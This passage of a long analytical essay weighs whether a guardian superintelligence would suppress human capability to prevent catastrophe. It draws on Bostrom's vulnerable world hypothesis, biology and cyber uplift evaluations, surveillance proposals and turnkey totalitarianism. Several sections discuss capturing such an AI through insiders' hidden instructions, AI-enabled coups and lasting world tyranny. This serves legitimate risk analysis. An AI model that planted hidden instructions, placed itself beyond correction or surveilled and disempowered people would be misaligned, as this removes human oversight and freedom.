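The share of capable people willing to do harm may also change. People who mean to do harm have more reason than others to learn a forbidden skill in secret, so a ban could remove mostly harmless people from N. Repression could also turn some otherwise harmless people into attackers.

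Finally, the calculation leaves out defenders. If halving the number of biologists cut attackers' chance of success by 7.5 percent but made each release 10 percent more likely to end in devastation, because vaccines came later, the total risk would rise by almost 2 percent. A guardian that could make the vaccines itself would avoid this problem.

### Dangers that suppression would miss

Suppressing human capability would do little about Type 2a vulnerabilities, since a state needs only a small staff of engineers to build the weapons. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning of a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Closing every university physics department would not have changed that decision.

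In Type 2b, the harmful act may need no special skill. Bostrom describes an action that almost anyone can take, which saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt that many people. The guardian could prevent this by suppression only if it took away something as ordinary as driving, when a tax or a fine might be enough.

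Suppression would reduce Type 0 accidents to the extent that fewer people ran risky experiments. But if the guardian carried on the research itself, it could cause the same accidents.

### How many people could do it now?

The best evidence on whether AI is increasing N in biology comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience were given eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had to work out without instructions how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

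The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube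 as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which means it does not show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues also note that newer systems, including some built for biology, make fewer of these errors. But the participants had an easier job than a real attacker, who would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps.

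Under the logarithmic sum, if AI made 1.4 times as many people capable and the willing share stayed the same, the risk would rise by at most about 4 percentage points. The elevenfold increase in Righetti's scenario would raise it by at most 26 points. Small changes in N matter little in either direction, so the important question is whether AI will multiply the number of capable people by ten or a hundred, which a trial of beginners using mid-2025 models can't show.

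AI has advanced further in computer attacks, which require no manual skill. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model still could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks.

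In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder describes the target in the second simulation as an industrial control system, and adds that AISI is building harder tests with active defenses.

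These results show how software can supply the skill for an attack, so that a person needs only access to the model, though breaking into one network is far less harmful than devastating civilization. A guardian that closed every course in computer security would achieve little if people could still download such a model. It would have to restrict the models too, which might make most of the restrictions on people unnecessary.

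### How many have tried?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the usual example of a group with both the will and the money to seek weapons of mass destruction. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on them in today's money. It tried several times to make biological weapons such as anthrax, failed, and turned to the nerve gas sarin. Bostrom thinks Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which also sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them. The apocalyptic residual therefore seems to be real, and everyone else has been safe so far largely because these weapons are hard to make.

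Difficulty also makes people give up. Using past plots, surveys and other evidence, Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, about 32 percent would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. If a weapon took a year to build instead of three months, three-quarters of those who would otherwise have persisted would give up, even if none of them lost the ability to build it. By the logarithmic sum, though, cutting the number of attackers to a quarter removes only 15 percent of the risk.

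Suppression is easiest when a dangerous technology is new. Bostrom points out that for the first few years only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use it. Screening job applicants there could then reduce the risk considerably, and would give society time to prepare other defenses.

### Is there a black ball at all?

These estimates concern known dangers, but the vulnerable world hypothesis is mainly about discoveries that nobody has made. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that technology is making small groups steadily more destructive. People say this about guns, germs, computer hacking and much else, but Hanson writes that he has never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

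Hanson quotes two other writers in support. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found it rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

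Hanson also warns that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, someone can imagine another that it would cause, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and immensely destructive procedures that would be almost impossible to control. His main example is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong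 spark, any of them could set the planet's surface alight.

Nielsen argues that an easy recipe could exist on Earth even though none has turned up in nature, because natural processes have randomly produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones. He also notes that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

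Nielsen's argument weakens Hanson's, because on the magnesium planet a data series on fires would have shown no upward trend until the last day. The absence of a trend is good evidence against a gradual rise in danger but weak evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery. However, the planet is invented, so it shows only that a recipe for ruin is possible somewhere, not that one is likely on Earth, and Nielsen does not claim to know of any.

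Nielsen adds that whether a recipe works depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. A virus that could otherwise cause a pandemic may do little in a population that is already immune. The guardian could therefore sometimes make a recipe harmless by changing the world, for example by vaccinating everyone, and would then not need to keep people from learning it.

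## Could a guardian prevent catastrophe and leave human capability intact?

Vaccinating everyone against a virus, or catching the people who try to release it, would protect people without keeping anyone ignorant of virology. Premise 4 of the argument is that measures like these are less reliable or more burdensome than keeping people incapable, and a guardian AI has a reason to suppress human capability only if that premise is true. In Bostrom's account, policing and governance make it safe for people to go on learning and inventing.

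### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his surveillance scheme the High-tech Panopticon, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for buildings in which a few guards could watch everyone. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with multidirectional cameras and microphones. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If they detect suspicious activity, they send the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

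People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

He calculates that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. That comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The $140 figure illustrates how far prices might fall and is not an estimate of the system's cost today.

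The human officers are a bottleneck. If the computers flagged each person once a year and an officer needed ten minutes to review each case, eight billion people would require about 1.3 billion hours of review, which is full-time work for some 670,000 officers. If the computers flagged each person once a week, the work would require about 35 million officers. In a variant Bostrom mentions, the system sends anonymized video to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alerts the authorities if at least 10 percent of them think it deserves investigation. That would occupy even more people, and most citizens would be poor judges of whether a step in a laboratory procedure was dangerous.

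### What a superintelligence could do better

A guardian AI could do the officers' work itself and look closely at every doubtful case, which would make false alarms much less harmful. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people, is plotting mass destruction, and a first check wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. A government that jailed them all would be intolerable, but the guardian could instead watch each of them more carefully for a few days, and most would never notice.

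It might also intrude less than human officers would. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think one could probably build a surveillance system with privacy guarantees by using AIs as monitors and wiping their memories. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

A watcher also has to understand what it sees. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, imagines showing the Manhattan Project to a military leader from the nineteenth century. He would infer from the secrecy and enormous scale that the Allies were doing something important, but he could not work out from the physics of his own time why they wanted so much uranium. Similarly, German commanders in the Second World War underestimated how much British air defense depended on radar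 stations and put too little effort into destroying the towers.

A superintelligence would understand far more science than any human plotter, so people could hardly surprise it in this way without help from an equally capable AI. That possibility would give the guardian a reason to restrict rival AIs, but much less reason to restrict what people learn.

Nielsen adds that defensive work can train and equip attackers. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US politicians and media offices, killing five people. The FBI said in 2008 that it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefense researcher who had helped investigate the attacks. A guardian that ran its own defenses would need no human staff with access to anthrax, but everyone would then depend on it.

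Speed is harder to improve. Bostrom worries that a laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might then explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments could have only hours or days to respond, while a Panopticon would take years to build. A guardian with the system already running could start looking for the new method at once. But to stop an attack that takes two minutes, it would also need a machine close enough to the attacker to intervene in that time.

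### From stopping an act to capping intelligence

Between watching everyone and keeping everyone ignorant, a guardian would have many intermediate options. The table orders them from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Measure | What it stops | What people lose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdict harmful acts | Attacks that the guardian notices in time | Privacy | The attack is very fast or looks like ordinary work |
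| Guard key materials | Attacks that need something rare, such as enriched uranium | Easy access for legitimate users | The materials are common or have substitutes |
| Offer a dangerous process only as a monitored service | Private misuse of equipment such as DNA synthesizers | Ownership of the equipment | Someone builds a private machine or disguises an order |
| Withhold particular knowledge | Attacks that depend on an idea few people would think of | The chance to study the idea and prepare for it | Someone leaks or rediscovers it |
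| Ban a field | Dangerous discoveries in that field, including unforeseen ones | All the field's benefits, unless the guardian supplies them | The danger comes from another field, or people already know enough |
| Cap general education or intelligence | Most attacks that need skill | Much of what people can do for themselves | The attack needs little skill |

Biology already has rules for materials. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such rules. They aren't coordinated globally, so an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and they mostly cover samples of microbes, although information and technology are becoming more important. A guardian with worldwide power would remove the first weakness but not the second, because someone who can build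 a virus from its genetic sequence doesn't need to steal a sample.

A customer can already send a company a list of DNA bases and receive the DNA by mail. According to Nielsen, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, did about 80 percent of this work as of 2024. They voluntarily check customers and compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens. If someone without permission orders a sequence too similar to a regulated pathogen's, the company refuses the order and tells the police.

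Nielsen considers this screening rudimentary and easy to evade, because it uses fairly simple methods to look for sequences that resemble known pathogens. About a fifth of the market is also outside the group. A guardian could cover every supplier and might work out what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Researchers would lose little, because many already order their DNA this way. Barnett and Scher likewise think that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks with little downside.

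Customers would lose some secrecy, since members of the consortium keep records of orders for at least eight years, and those records could reveal their plans. Nielsen describes proposals to encrypt the sequences before screening and to store encrypted records that a third party could unlock if a new pandemic agent appeared. A collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype with some of these protections.

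A company that sells an AI model could restrict access to the model's dangerous functions in a similar way. The public version would refuse to help with advanced computer attacks, and only a small group of approved users would get the full version. Most customers would still have a very capable general model.

Such refusals would probably also hinder some defenders. A security engineer who wants to prove that a hospital's network has a weakness may need the same working attack as an intruder, so a refusal that stops the intruder stops her too. This harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the weaknesses she would have found and repaired. A single company could not prevent a competitor from selling the same capability without restrictions, but a guardian with worldwide power could.

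Two US laws already restrict particular knowledge without stopping students from learning nuclear physics. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government declassifies it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it does not bind an inventor who never applies for a patent.

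Secrets like these are hard to keep. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment continue business as usual. Bostrom notes that the chance of someone publishing rises toward certainty as more people are able to. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. A guardian could intercept the publication, but that would be censorship. People could not check whether the secret was dangerous, and fewer of them could work on countermeasures.

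A guardian can withhold some information with little loss of human capability. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has criticized researchers for seeking out animal viruses that could cause pandemics and publishing their genomes in a list ranked by threat. If the guardian withheld that list, virologists would keep all their skills and nearly all their knowledge.

Banning a field is a much blunter measure. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in a 1955 essay that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". The physics of the early twentieth century looked harmless until people saw how to use it to make a nuclear weapon. To be sure of preventing the bomb, a guardian in 1905 would have had to stop research that later led to transistors and lasers, and it would have needed to see the danger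 decades before anyone else did.

A general cap on education or intelligence would be broader still. It would affect billions of people who posed no danger, and might still fail to stop an attacker who had simple instructions or a capable machine. But limits can vary between groups. Ćirković describes Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which people choose among communities with different cultures, and "tech locks" hold each community at its own technological level. Members of one community can crossbreed maize but cannot splice genes. Someone who wants to splice genes can presumably live elsewhere, so the locks don't limit humanity as a whole. A protection-maximizing guardian would have little reason to accept this arrangement if the dangerous technology remained available in even one community.

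### When incapacity beats interdiction

A guardian that stops attempts must be extraordinarily reliable if a single success can destroy civilization. Suppose 8,000 people a year each make one attempt, and the guardian stops 99.99 percent of them. An average of 0.8 attempts a year would still succeed, so the chance of at least one success in the first year would be 55 percent. To keep the risk below 1 percent over a century, the guardian could miss only about one attempt in 80 million.

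That figure assumes that new plotters replace every one the guardian catches. If the 8,000 are the entire apocalyptic residual and the guardian keeps those it catches from trying again, later attempts can come only from new members. At one in a million of roughly 130 million births a year, there would be about 130 new plotters annually. Together with the original 8,000, they would make some 21,000 attempts over the century. The guardian could then miss about one in 2 million, which is still very demanding but allows a miss rate forty times higher.

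How much time the guardian has matters even more. Suppose it has a chance q of noticing an attacker on each day of preparation, and the preparation takes T days. The chance that it misses the attacker altogether is

(1 − q)^T

If q is 10 percent, the guardian misses 90 percent of attacks that take one day to prepare, 4 percent of those that take 30 days, and about 1 in 13,000 of those that take 90 days. So even a guardian with a low chance of detecting an attack on any given day is likely to catch a slow attacker.

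This assumes that the guardian has an independent chance of noticing the preparations each day. If they look exactly like vaccine research, it may overlook them on the ninetieth day for the same reason as on the first, and closing the laboratory would be more reliable than monitoring it. However, the guardian could often make the two look different. It could require researchers to register their experiments in advance, or carry out the most dangerous step for them, so that anyone who did that step privately would stand out.

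The case for incapacity is stronger when attacks are very fast. In one of Bostrom's examples, almost anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. To interdict this, the guardian would need a way to intervene in every kitchen. But suppression would also be very difficult because, as in the easy-nukes story, the materials would be everywhere and people would keep rediscovering the method. The guardian would have to take away so much science and so many ordinary goods that people could hardly maintain a modern civilization themselves. The features that defeat interdiction often make suppression fail too, or make it extremely harmful.

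The case for suppression is strongest when an attack takes years to learn but little time to carry out. Suppose a specialist with ten years of training could make a plague from ordinary supplies in an afternoon. The guardian would have ten years to stop someone from becoming a specialist, but only an afternoon to stop the attack. Even so, it might let people train and then put sensors and machines around each specialist, which would be much easier for 5,000 specialists than for eight billion people. Keeping people from learning the skill is clearly better only if there are too many specialists to guard this closely, or if the attack is too fast for a machine in the same room to stop.

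Premise 4 is therefore plausible for some attacks but implausible as a general rule. Where it holds, the guardian has a reason to withhold a particular skill or material, but not education in general.

### Making attacks less dangerous

A guardian can tolerate more missed attacks if each one does less damage. One way to reduce the damage is differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, but the practice is much older. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandberg) gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thought in ancient China that developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

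The strategy can work even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because the order still matters. If a vaccine arrives before the virus it protects against, fewer people die. Bostrom points out that even a one-month delay could be important if a technology poses a significant risk every month until a defense is ready. He would have researchers avoid biological weapons and forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. He would promote disease monitoring, better air filters and methods of detecting secret weapons programs.

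Scientists and companies find this hard because they compete with each other and often can't tell where their work will lead. A guardian could coordinate them and do much of the protective research itself. Slowing a dangerous line of research would still suppress human capability, but only in a narrow area, and the suppression could end once the defense was ready.

The guardian would need something like Ćirković's map of possible technologies to choose which ones to slow. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about halting technology to that of a driver whose car has broken down and who sees no hope of finding the fault among tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic, however, knows how the main groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković thinks experts could know technology in the same way, without a detailed description of every invention. Mathematical methods for ranking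 technologies under uncertainty already exist, and one group has applied them to the aerospace industry.

Ćirković considers the objection that technology is too complex to map, and replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris, and von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computer technology had reached its limits. Ćirković concedes that such cases do not prove that a map is possible. They also count against him, because they show that even brilliant people who knew a technology well could not predict where it would lead, which mapping would require. A superintelligence might do much better. But a complete map would also show an attacker where to look, so the guardian would probably keep part of it secret.

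Defensive acceleration, an idea associated with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, depends less on controlling attackers. It calls for investing so heavily in defensive technology that people with powerful AI or new weapons can't do much harm with them. If it worked, the guardian could leave people all their skills and watch them less closely.

Barnett and Scher doubt that it would work on its own. Some attackers are willing to die, so threats of retaliation won't deter them, and defenders would need effective protection against every weapon of mass destruction. They expect some technologies, particularly biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against. They suggest adding strict controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies, which would mean the guardian was again guarding materials.

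Nielsen asks why societies produce too little safety. Markets are good at providing safety when a danger is obvious and harms the customer quickly. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Markets are bad at it when the harm is slow or falls on other people. Refrigerator manufacturers switched to CFCs because leaks of ammonia, the earlier coolant, had killed people. Scientists took decades to understand that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and governments then had to agree on a treaty to replace them.

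One of Nielsen's proposals is to tax AI systems in proportion to the danger they pose to third parties. Developers could still build them but would have to pay for the risk. He admits the danger would be very hard to price. Even for carbon emissions, which are easy to measure, three successive US administrations put the damage at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200 a tonne. A tax would also not deter the apocalyptic residual, though it might slow the spread of products that group could use.

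Nielsen also proposes "Provably Beneficial Surveillance", which would have to be good enough to prevent catastrophic threats while remaining compatible with liberal values or even strengthening them. He suggests dividing power among institutions that have reasons to check each other, and using cryptography to limit what each can see. He calls this an idea of last resort and does not claim to know that it is possible.

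Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the vaccine company HelixNano, imagines a more distant possibility in which everyone would carry sensors that detect pathogens and adjust the body's immune response to prevent infection. This would protect people even from a virus the guardian failed to intercept, although Nielsen notes that an attacker could try to take over the sensors.

### Attacks with no adequate defense

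All these defenses may fail against some weapons. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technologies exist. His clearest example is a cheap and easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds this implausible, but says the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He takes more seriously the danger of tiny machines that copy themselves and spread out of control. Bostrom accepts that differential development offers no lasting solution if destruction remains easier than defense even once technology is about as advanced as it can be.

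However, a guardian might still be able to stop someone from building a weapon that nobody can defend against. No shield could protect a city from a black hole, but if the machine that made one took six months to assemble, a guardian that watched everyone would probably find the machine. Suppression is the only protection if the weapon can also be built too quickly to interrupt, or if building it looks too much like ordinary work.

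In that case the guardian would have good reason to close the relevant branch of science, and people could keep whatever knowledge did not lead to the recipe. Its choice would be harder if it suspected a dominant recipe existed but did not know which branch led to it. It could close the most suspicious branches, search them itself, and reopen any where it found nothing. But a failed search would not prove that a branch was safe, and a guardian that demanded proof might never reopen any.

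## What if the system of control is captured or turned against people?

A guardian that watches everyone and decides which branches of science stay open could do terrible harm if the wrong people controlled it. Premise 6 of the argument for suppression is that guardian failure, including this kind, is improbable enough to ignore. Turnkey totalitarianism is a system of total control that people build for a limited purpose, but that someone could use for oppression simply by deciding to. This could happen even if its builders meant well and it had worked as they promised for decades.

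### Where the idea comes from

One early use of the phrase comes from William Binney, a former official who had largely automated the US National Security Agency's (NSA) worldwide eavesdropping network. In a 2012 *Wired* interview quoted by the digital-rights group EFF (2012), Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state." He based this partly on where the NSA had put its equipment. He said the agency could have collected only international traffic by tapping just the coastal stations where undersea cables come ashore, but it chose switching buildings around the country, which also gave it most domestic traffic. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House subcommittee that the agency had neither the authority nor the equipment to collect such communications inside the United States. EFF, which was suing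 the agency at the time, said it had evidence to the contrary.

Julian Sanchez, a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, made the underlying argument in *A Reply to Epstein and Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program* (2013). Two other scholars had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, partly on the ground that critics could not name a single abuse. Sanchez disputed that claim, but he also argued that a clean record would not settle the matter. He imagined a law that put cameras in every home and let the police turn them on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove, and they would be "too potent a tool of control" if the wrong people came to power. People who were not wicked could do the same harm out of panic or misplaced confidence in their own judgment. Salon reprinted the passage as *Turnkey totalitarianism*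 (2013), and that headline later became the usual name for the problem.

Bostrom quotes the same passage as a difficulty for one of his own suggestions. To prepare for a sudden Type 1 vulnerability, he suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and barely use it until they needed it. He concedes that even on standby, such a system would make oppression more likely, whether or not its builders ever intended to activate it fully.

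A guardian could leave surveillance cameras off until a threat appeared, but it couldn't wait that long to suppress a skill, because people would already have learned it. If it ended the teaching of virology as a precaution and this proved unnecessary, training new virologists would take years, and longer if nobody was left to teach them.

### Three ways to turn the key

A faction could gain command of the guardian. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would cause, explains why automation makes coups more dangerous. Dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials who can desert them, but an army and a bureaucracy run by loyal AI would not desert. Plotters could take over an automated army through political subversion, a cyberattack, or hidden instructions planted by insiders. The plotters might be foreign enemies, employees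 of the company that built the system, or politicians trying to stay in office. The paper adds that a cyberattack is especially tempting because the attacker gains control of the weapons the enemy loses.

Capturing the guardian would give someone far more power than capturing an army, because the guardian would be a singleton and its commander could prevent any countercoup. The easiest time to capture it would probably be before launch, while its designers were still writing its goals and it could not yet defend itself. If 200 people could plant a hidden instruction, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 18 percent. Reviewers might catch most attempts, but they would have to do so before the guardian took power. The designers could prevent capture after launch by building a guardian that took orders from nobody, but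 then nobody could correct a mistake.

Suppressing human capability would slightly reduce the threat from outsiders, because people who know nothing about computers can't hack the guardian. But the designers and officials with special access are the most able to capture it, and they would be the last to lose their skills.

The guardian's mandate could also widen step by step, without a coup and perhaps without bad intentions. In December 2013, Julian Sanchez told the Senate Judiciary Committee (*Statement of Julian Sanchez*, 2013) that a pattern was emerging in several areas of US intelligence, beginning with a legal power that the public had understood to be broad but still limited to particular targets. For example, the Patriot Act let investigators demand records "relevant to an investigation", and James Sensenbrenner, one of its authors, said that Congress had meant targeted information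 for specific cases. Sanchez recounts in his Cato Institute post that the government reasoned that all American phone records were relevant, because they plausibly included some that an investigation would need one day.

A guardian with orders to withhold dangerous knowledge could reason in the same way. Almost any subject could someday help an attacker. Chemistry helps people make explosives, and statistics helps them plan an epidemic. Each ban would seem a small loss compared with the catastrophe it might prevent, and nobody could identify the discoveries it had prevented. If the guardian banned 1 percent of the remaining subjects every year and never lifted a ban, people would lose half of all subjects in 69 years without a dramatic change in any one year.

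Bostrom expects surveillance to spread in a similarly undramatic way. Companies want to target advertisements, the public wants to stop child abuse and small terrorist attacks, and authoritarian governments want to watch their opponents. Each of these goals leads to more monitoring, until "one more turn of the screw" would be enough to produce the High-tech Panopticon.

Finally, the lawful authorities could use the guardian's powers for other ends without changing its formal mandate. Sanchez cites reports by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, who found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records. Agents had improperly acquired journalists' phone records, used national security powers in cases unrelated to national security, and made false statements in affidavits. When superiors discovered this several years later, some tried to cover it up. Other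 uses were legal. The law on foreign intelligence wiretaps lets the government keep evidence of ordinary crimes, including those unrelated to intelligence.

These abuses, which an official inspector found, are small compared with totalitarianism. They show that misuse can continue for years in a democracy with courts and a free press, but also that those institutions can eventually find it. A guardian's abuses would be much harder to find if nobody outside it understood how it worked.

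The lawful authorities might also have majority support. A system built to prevent acts that almost everyone opposes, such as destroying a city, could be used to stop other acts too, and Bostrom warns that surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority control every part of life. People with unusual beliefs could no longer stay anonymous, and others might become bland and guarded because they thought everything they said was on the record.

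### What suppression adds to surveillance

People under surveillance still have their skills. If the authorities began to abuse the system, engineers could build a communications network outside it, and doctors could keep hospitals open while they disconnected the guardian. Programmers could search its software for hidden instructions and show a court what they found. Very good surveillance might catch them early, but no ruler could be sure it always would.

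People with useful skills can also refuse to work. Rulers who need engineers to run the power grid have to give them something in return. In the world that the suppression argument describes, people have lost their skills and the guardian supplies food, medicine and electricity, so a general strike would accomplish nothing. Rulers who controlled the guardian could also cut off supplies to a rebellious city, whose people would no longer know how to produce their own.

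Bostrom considers a leader who wants to kill a large part of the population. Today, the prospect of revolt and economic collapse would usually deter such a leader. An AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace workers would remove both deterrents. Bostrom classifies such killing as a special case of a Type 2a vulnerability if it reaches the threshold of devastation. Even a guardian that cared only about preventing mass death would therefore have to worry about its own capture. But Bostrom also thinks that in many such scenarios the leader would have less reason to kill anyone, because the AI police could keep the leader in power without killing, and a small share of the wealth created by automation could support everyone comfortably.

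Suppression matters most for how long an abuse lasts. Suppose the system falls into abuse with probability a each year, and that once it has, people restore it with probability r each year. In the long run, they spend this share of their time under abuse:

a / (a + r)

Suppose the chance that an abuse starts in a given year, a, is 1 percent, and the chance that people end it in a given year, r, is 5 percent. An abuse then lasts 20 years on average, and people spend about 17 percent of their time under one. If suppression cuts r to 0.1 percent, an abuse lasts a thousand years on average, and people spend 91 percent of their time under one. To return to 17 percent, suppression would also have to make abuses start fifty times less often. These numbers are invented, but they show why a guardian can't judge suppression only by whether it makes capture less likely. Losing the ability to recover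 can easily harm people more than a lower chance of capture helps them.

### Could a world tyranny last?

Past tyrannies have eventually fallen, often because of outside pressure or a struggle over succession. Bostrom says a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end everywhere, because the regime would never allow anyone to try alternatives that might be better. It would also have no neighbors whose success could discredit it.

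In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats lasting totalitarianism as a global catastrophic risk in its own right. He argues, as he had earlier on the economics site Econlib (2005), that totalitarian regimes last only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in the system. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to demoralizing foreign influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger is movement toward world government.

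A captured guardian AI would not age, so its owners could pass it on and it would still enforce the founders' wishes after they had died. It would also have no rivals that could overtake it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, much as a constitution or a scripture preserves an institution's principles for centuries. Better lie detectors could help find dissenters, and technology that changed people's preferences could make their children loyal too. The guardian's surveillance could also expose coup plots, so it would protect whichever government was in power, good or bad.

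Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, he calls this an unconditional probability, meaning that it reflects everything he knows and assumes no particular future. He admits that it involves a good deal of guesswork. He did not derive it from a model or a set of past cases, so its main value is as evidence that someone who has studied the question considers the danger far from negligible.

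Caplan's 5 percent estimate covers all futures, including those in which the world stays divided and no world tyranny is possible. The probability of lasting tyranny once a world government exists must be higher, and it is the more relevant figure for a guardian. If a world government had a one-in-four chance of forming over the period his estimate covers, the estimate would imply a 20 percent chance that such a government would become a lasting tyranny. A guardian AI would be a singleton from its first day, so its designers should start from the higher figure. If they argued that good goals would make it safer than an ordinary world government, they would have to show this.

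Caplan's 5 percent chance of tyranny, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.005 percent a year, or about a thirtieth of Righetti's present-day estimate for a deliberately caused epidemic. But such an epidemic would end, while the tyranny Caplan describes would rule everyone for at least a thousand years. Caplan argues that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily lead to something worse.

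The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that institutions that monitor dangerous technology could centralize power, and that totalitarians could then capture them. But it does not consider a permanent lock-in particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. That argument is reasonable for a national government, but much less reassuring for a guardian AI that had already suppressed human capability. A superintelligence could probably solve the technical problems, citizens would have lost most of their means of resistance, and no part of the world would be outside the guardian's control.

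### Can safeguards prevent capture?

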